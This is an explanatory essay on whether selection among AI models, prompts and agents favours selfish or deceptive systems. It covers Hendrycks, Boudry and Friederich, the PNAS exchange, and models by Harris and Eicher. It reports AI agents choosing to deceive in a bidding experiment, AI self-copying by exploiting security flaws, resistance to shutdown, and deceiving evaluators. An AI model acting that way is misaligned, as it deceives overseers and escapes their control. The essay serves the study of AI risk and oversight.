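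Falahati and colleagues model a cycle in which an AI model's owner filters its outputs and trains the next model on those it keeps, and the public then decides which of the new model's outputs to keep and share. They prove that if the owner and the public share some favourite outputs, all others eventually disappear. They assume that preferences stay fixed, that training reproduces the chosen outputs exactly, and that curated AI text eventually far outweighs the original data.

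Including human text in the training data limits the effect of selection. Suppose a quarter of the training text consists of AI outputs chosen by the best-of-16 selector, and the rest is human text that skips confirmation in 5% of cases. If each new model exactly reproduces this mixture, the rate of skipping confirmation rises from 5% to 18%, then to 28%, and levels off at about 29%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) also treats real data as stabilising, but adds that people's preferences may change along with the models.

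Roe and colleagues tested a small version of this route by training models on free-form documents written by their predecessors. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. But nobody selected the documents, so the trials show only that traits rarely grow substantially without selection.

The idea that the public's choices have already made some disposition more common in commercial models is still conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to trace the disposition from one model's published text into another model's behaviour and rule out other causes. This would be difficult because developers collect many of the same pages, so their new models may resemble one another without any of them resembling a particular parent. As with a shared store of notes, descent is easier to trace between texts than between models.

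### Training as development or as transmission

Choosing outputs for a training set still counts as non-gradient selection, because the choice itself doesn't change any weights. If the developer deletes the chosen outputs before training, the model stays at 5%. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the score directly to calculate the weight change.

When the current model has just written the outputs, training on the chosen ones pushes the weights in the same direction as a basic reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for chosen outputs and 0 for the rest. The practical difference is that developers can also use a file of chosen outputs to train other models, including another company's, years later.

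Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, instead treats gradient descent within one training run as "developmental optimisation", comparable to an organism's growth, and argues that selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages. Developers copy, modify and distil some models and abandon others. These lineages undergo Darwinian evolution if they meet the usual three conditions. Heredity here means that new models inherit much of their parents' structure.

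In a small experiment, Dalla Riva gave tiny language models training recipes that set what share of their training data was code with brackets, then selected models that could tell valid code from code with scrambled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. The models inherited their recipes and developed the selected ability through training.

Dalla Riva considers the conditions more plausible in such experiments than in commercial markets, where a model's success can depend on its rivals and the tasks keep changing. Engineers also design improvements deliberately and borrow them from other companies.

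The two views are compatible because one tracks lineages of models and the other tracks outputs. When a teacher's outputs train a separate student, training is both how the student develops and how it inherits from the teacher. When a company retrains its only customer-service model every week, there may be no competing lineages, so on Dalla Riva's view the model is only developing. Its rate of skipping confirmation can still climb from 5% to 65% in two rounds, because its outputs compete for places in the training set.

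## Which dispositions inheritance favours and who controls the copying

An agent can inherit the habit of asking for confirmation as easily as the habit of skipping it. Skipping became more common in the earlier examples because the selector preferred it. If the selector had preferred asking, the same copying and training would have made the agents more careful. Predicting which dispositions will spread therefore requires knowing what counts as success for an agent and who decides that.

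Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from evolutionary theory. Some expect competition to favour AI systems that deceive people and resist control. Others expect people to breed obedient AI systems, much as they have bred obedient dogs.

### The case that selection favours selfish AIs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known version of the pessimistic argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

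Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions to support the premise about AI development. Agents will vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what already exists. Some agents will spread more than others, for example because they are cheaper, more accurate or harder to switch off.

This argument requires little resemblance between generations. Hendrycks calls the condition "retention" and counts any influence from earlier generations, including reuse of the same training data. But data that every developer uses makes systems similar through a common cause, not heredity. The premise can still hold, because copied prompts, stored notes and distillation can all meet the stricter comparative standard.

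If the conditions are met, selection can happen, but it may not outweigh deliberate design. Hendrycks relies on competition to argue that it will. If an AI has run a company's advertising for a year without needing correction, the company may stop checking its work to save money, and rivals that keep checking may fall behind. Hendrycks argues that anyone who expects selection to be negligible has to show that AIs will adapt slowly, differ little or face little competition.

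The other premise depends on the meaning of "selfish", which Hendrycks uses for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would spread more slowly than one for killing them. Similarly, an AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break it can do, as well as some profitable illegal things. A company will also more readily switch off an agent it can easily do without than one its daily operations depend on.

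This definition is broad enough to count an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless, or if it helps other AIs but not people. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness in this sense doesn't necessarily involve seeking power or even self-preservation, because an agent might spread its information better by giving up resources to its copies. Evidence that selection favours selfish AIs would therefore not by itself show that it favours AIs that try to take control.

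Hendrycks also sees little use in distinguishing natural selection from selection by people, because a manager who must choose the most competitive agent or lose business has little freedom. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Developers who select against selfish traits may only make their own agents less competitive, while others build the agents that spread.

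### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that a population can meet these conditions to different degrees. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which has a dimension for each way in which evolution can be more or less typical. These dimensions include copying fidelity, whether small changes in design usually cause small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

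AI development differs greatly from typical biological evolution in several ways. Engineers can make large, planned changes instead of waiting for small, random ones. Companies borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix. The most important difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that people with some foresight decide what to keep.

Agents' mixed ancestry matters less if we track instructions rather than whole agents, because a copied instruction still has a clear parent. Borrowing can even make a trait spread faster, because its spread no longer depends on the growth of the company that first used it.

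Boudry and Friederich's argument about foresight is stronger. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. The minimal meaning includes deliberate breeding, but the tendency to produce selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criterion. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The dogs varied in temperament, inherited it and differed in reproductive success, so their breeding met all of Lewontin's conditions even though it made them less aggressive.

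Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

They add that domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how efficiently they kill. The comparison with dogs therefore shows only that breeders can get docile AI systems if they want docility and can recognise it.

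Competition might still prevent breeders from getting what they want, but Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because passengers, regulators or courts penalised unsafe designs. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

They concede that AI has so many uses that regulators will struggle to list everything that could go wrong, and that engineers understand neural networks less well than aircraft. But breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics, sometimes with bad results, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous. The comparison with aviation is also weaker because a plane crash is public, whereas an agent that skips confirmation may do so thousands of times before anyone loses an important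 file.

Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could "go feral" and compete for money and computing power if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. Many generations of this competition could produce AI systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Even then, the two philosophers think sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection would no longer be blind.

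### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. A small-scale example is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasitic programs and other programs that parasitise them.

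The distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues trust breeding much less. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect how well people could control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may affect control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that if control over reproduction is imperfect, selection will most strongly favour traits that help AI systems escape it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

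Müller and colleagues also doubt that there is a single breeder. In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they observe that anyone can cheaply copy and modify openly available models and agent templates, and that many users and competitors therefore shape which ones succeed. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, and an attacker for the ability to cause damage.

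Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs, and they produced a great variety rather than one dangerous type. If a company selects an AI for how addictive it is, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes. Boudry also denies that greater ability brings a desire to escape control, because chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control.

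The chess example shows that ability and motive don't always occur together. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while many agents can run code and use the internet. People can also lose control of an agent that has no motive to escape, for instance if it becomes too capable for them to check its work.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which programming agents rewrite their own code. They see such systems as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry objects that people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring. Both descriptions are accurate, because people let the agents produce new variants but still set the criterion for selecting among them.

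Boudry condensed these objections into a commentary for PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Suppose an agent has a dangerous fault that appears in one session in 100,000. A test of 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it, but ten million sessions of ordinary use would trigger it about 100 times.

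Müller and colleagues also argue that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Because the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society, they want regulation before there is proof.

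In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the benefits people lose when they block a technology. Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's wing pattern is deceptive because moths that fool predators leave more offspring. According to Boudry, a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

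That is true of a chatbot answer that nobody reuses, but not of a prompt that a company copies because it wins sales. The bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues came close to the second case. After revisions that gave no guidance about honesty, explicit choices to deceive appeared in Gemini's recorded reflections in 80% of turns and in Qwen's in 60%. The experiment lacked Boudry's feedback loop, but a company could create that loop by giving the most successful bidder's prompt to its other agents.

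The two sides are closer on policy than their arguments suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt down the escaped ones, while Müller and colleagues fear that evolving AI could come to dominate or replace humans. They want complete central human control over AI reproduction.

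### Disagreements about words and about facts

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Hendrycks and Boudry could agree on every event in a company's history and still disagree on whether its agents had undergone natural selection. They could also disagree on whether an agent is selfish if it is hard to switch off because staff depend on it. Such an agent can be selfish by Hendrycks's definition, but Boudry and Friederich would call an advanced AI selfish only if its own continued existence were one of its unconditional goals.

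*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) avoids this by treating reproductive success and human interests as separate quantities. A company could measure how quickly each kind of agent spreads and, separately, how often each kind loses customers' files. If the fastest-spreading kind also loses the most files, the company has a problem whether or not anyone calls those agents selfish.

The factual disagreements are harder to avoid. They are about whether selecting for ability makes agents harder to correct, whether buyers and developers notice and reject deceptive agents, and how close AI systems are to reproducing without permission.

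Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each deployment for five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later agents;
- whether it can modify them;
- what rewards or pressures favour some versions over others;
- what access it has to outside resources, such as cloud computers.

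They also want developers of high-impact agents to record which prompts, memories and models descend from which. Such records would help with regulation, and researchers could use them to compare agents with their actual parents and see whether deceptive versions leave more descendants than honest ones.

### Breeding with an imperfect test

Breeding AI for docility works only if the breeder can recognise docility. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfish aims. They find this argument close to circular, because an AI with selfish aims to hide must already be selfish. They add that for the process to count as Darwinian, deceptive AI systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it.

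Harris's model of self-designing programs avoids the circularity, because it needs no hidden aims. In one version, Harris divides a program's fitness into two parts:

fitness = contribution from real capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a locked copy, the average of each part approaches its highest reachable value. Selection then produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

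Suppose two locked lines of programs are equally capable, and capability contributes 8 units to each line's fitness. One line gains 2 more units by deceiving the people who allocate computing power. The honest line then multiplies by 8 per generation and the deceptive line by 10. If the lines start at equal size, the deceptive line makes up about 99% of the two combined after twenty generations, even if no program in either line wants anything.

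Besides its assumptions about fitness and locked copies, the result assumes that capability and deception vary independently, that deceptive programs are as good as others at designing capable successors, and that the evaluators never respond to deception. If the evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing power, deception would reduce fitness instead of increasing it. Boudry expects this from AI companies, which retrain their models when they find deceptive behaviour. The disagreement is therefore about how much deception the evaluators miss.

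Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than on human judgement. This would remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, but Harris accepts that programs could still exploit faults in the task. A criterion can also be accurate but incomplete. Token counts are objective, yet in the simulated market that charged for tokens, the agents' accuracy fell to 10%. Objective tests also cannot fully measure much of what people want from an agent, such as a tactful reply to a complaint.

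Even a good criterion may not prevent rare disasters. Harris shows that the expected benefit to people settles at a predictable level if programs' average benefit varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits. If a single program can do unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even when almost all programs have nearly the highest possible fitness.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection by a test that doesn't distinguish good traits from bad ones. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its true value to the world and another for its effect on the model's test score. A belief is deceptive if its value is negative but it raises the score. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and in the simplest versions of the simulation their offspring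 are exact copies.

One version draws the beliefs from three clusters.

| Cluster | Average true value | Average effect on test score |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. When it supplied 50%, about 55% were.

The 10% and 32% in the first result use different definitions, so they don't show a threefold increase. The 10% counts only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with a negative value and a positive effect on the score, including some from the neutral cluster. For example, if the neutral cluster supplied 45% of the beliefs at the start and a third of those met the broader definition, they would have made up 15% of all beliefs. If almost all the beliefs in the deceptive cluster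 met it too, the starting share would have been about 25%.

The set-up also determines much of the result. Benign and deceptive beliefs raise the score equally on average, so the test mainly removes neutral beliefs, which increases the share of both other clusters. If the initial shares were 10% deceptive, 45% neutral and 45% benign, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive share to about 18% (10 ÷ 55). The simulation therefore shows how deception can persist and become more common under a test that cannot detect it, but not that deception outcompetes honesty.

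Eicher also varied the correlation between test scores and true value in a version of the model without clusters. About 35% of the final beliefs were deceptive when there was no correlation, and none were when the correlation was perfect. Changing how strongly scores affected reproduction made little difference to this share, so a breeder in this model would reduce deception more by improving the test than by selecting more strictly.

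In a more complex version, improving the test over time lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the models' scores. Combining this with mutation and new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the share by 8.7 points without a significant loss in scores. New questions alone did not help and reduced the average true value. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether the best result needed all three.

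### Many breeders and no common direction

A company can control every copy of its agents and still have little influence over which agents become common. Hendrycks expects companies to copy designs more capable than their own, and this copying can change a whole industry even if no agent reproduces on its own.

Suppose 100 companies each run an agent that manages files. Ten of them use a set-up that skips confirmation and therefore works faster. Each month, a fifth of the companies look at one other company, chosen at random, and adopt its set-up if it is faster. On average,

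new share = old share + 0.2 × old share × (1 − old share)

The share of companies whose agents skip confirmation rises from 10% to about 53% after a year and 93% after two years. Managers approve every copy and could refuse any. All 100 companies might prefer an industry in which every agent asks for confirmation first, but no company can make that choice for the whole industry.

Boudry and Friederich would call these agents domesticated, and Hendrycks would say they are undergoing natural selection. Both descriptions fit, and the forecast is the same under either. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can lead to results nobody intended. Boudry's point that many breeders produce variety, as they did with dogs, holds only if the breeders want different things, and here they all compare speed. If they compared the number of lost files instead, the same copying would spread the confirmation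 step.

A company that refuses to copy the faster set-up protects its own customers but does not reverse the trend. If twenty careful companies refuse permanently, the faster set-up's share levels off at 80%. Central control over copying, which Müller and colleagues recommend, would not necessarily help. An authority that approved whichever set-up was fastest would produce the same industry, perhaps sooner. Similarly, the populations in Lo and Zhao's model approached a wrong target as quickly as the right one.

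Changing what the companies are rewarded for would have more effect. Suppose skipping confirmation saves a company $1 per task but destroys files worth $2,000 in one task out of 1,000, an average loss of $2 per task. If customers bear that loss, companies that compare their costs will copy the set-up that skips confirmation. If the companies have to pay compensation, skipping costs them $1 more per task than it saves, and they will copy the set-up that asks for confirmation. This depends on customers noticing the missing files and showing that the agent deleted them. If they can do so in fewer than half of cases, skipping is still cheaper for the companies.
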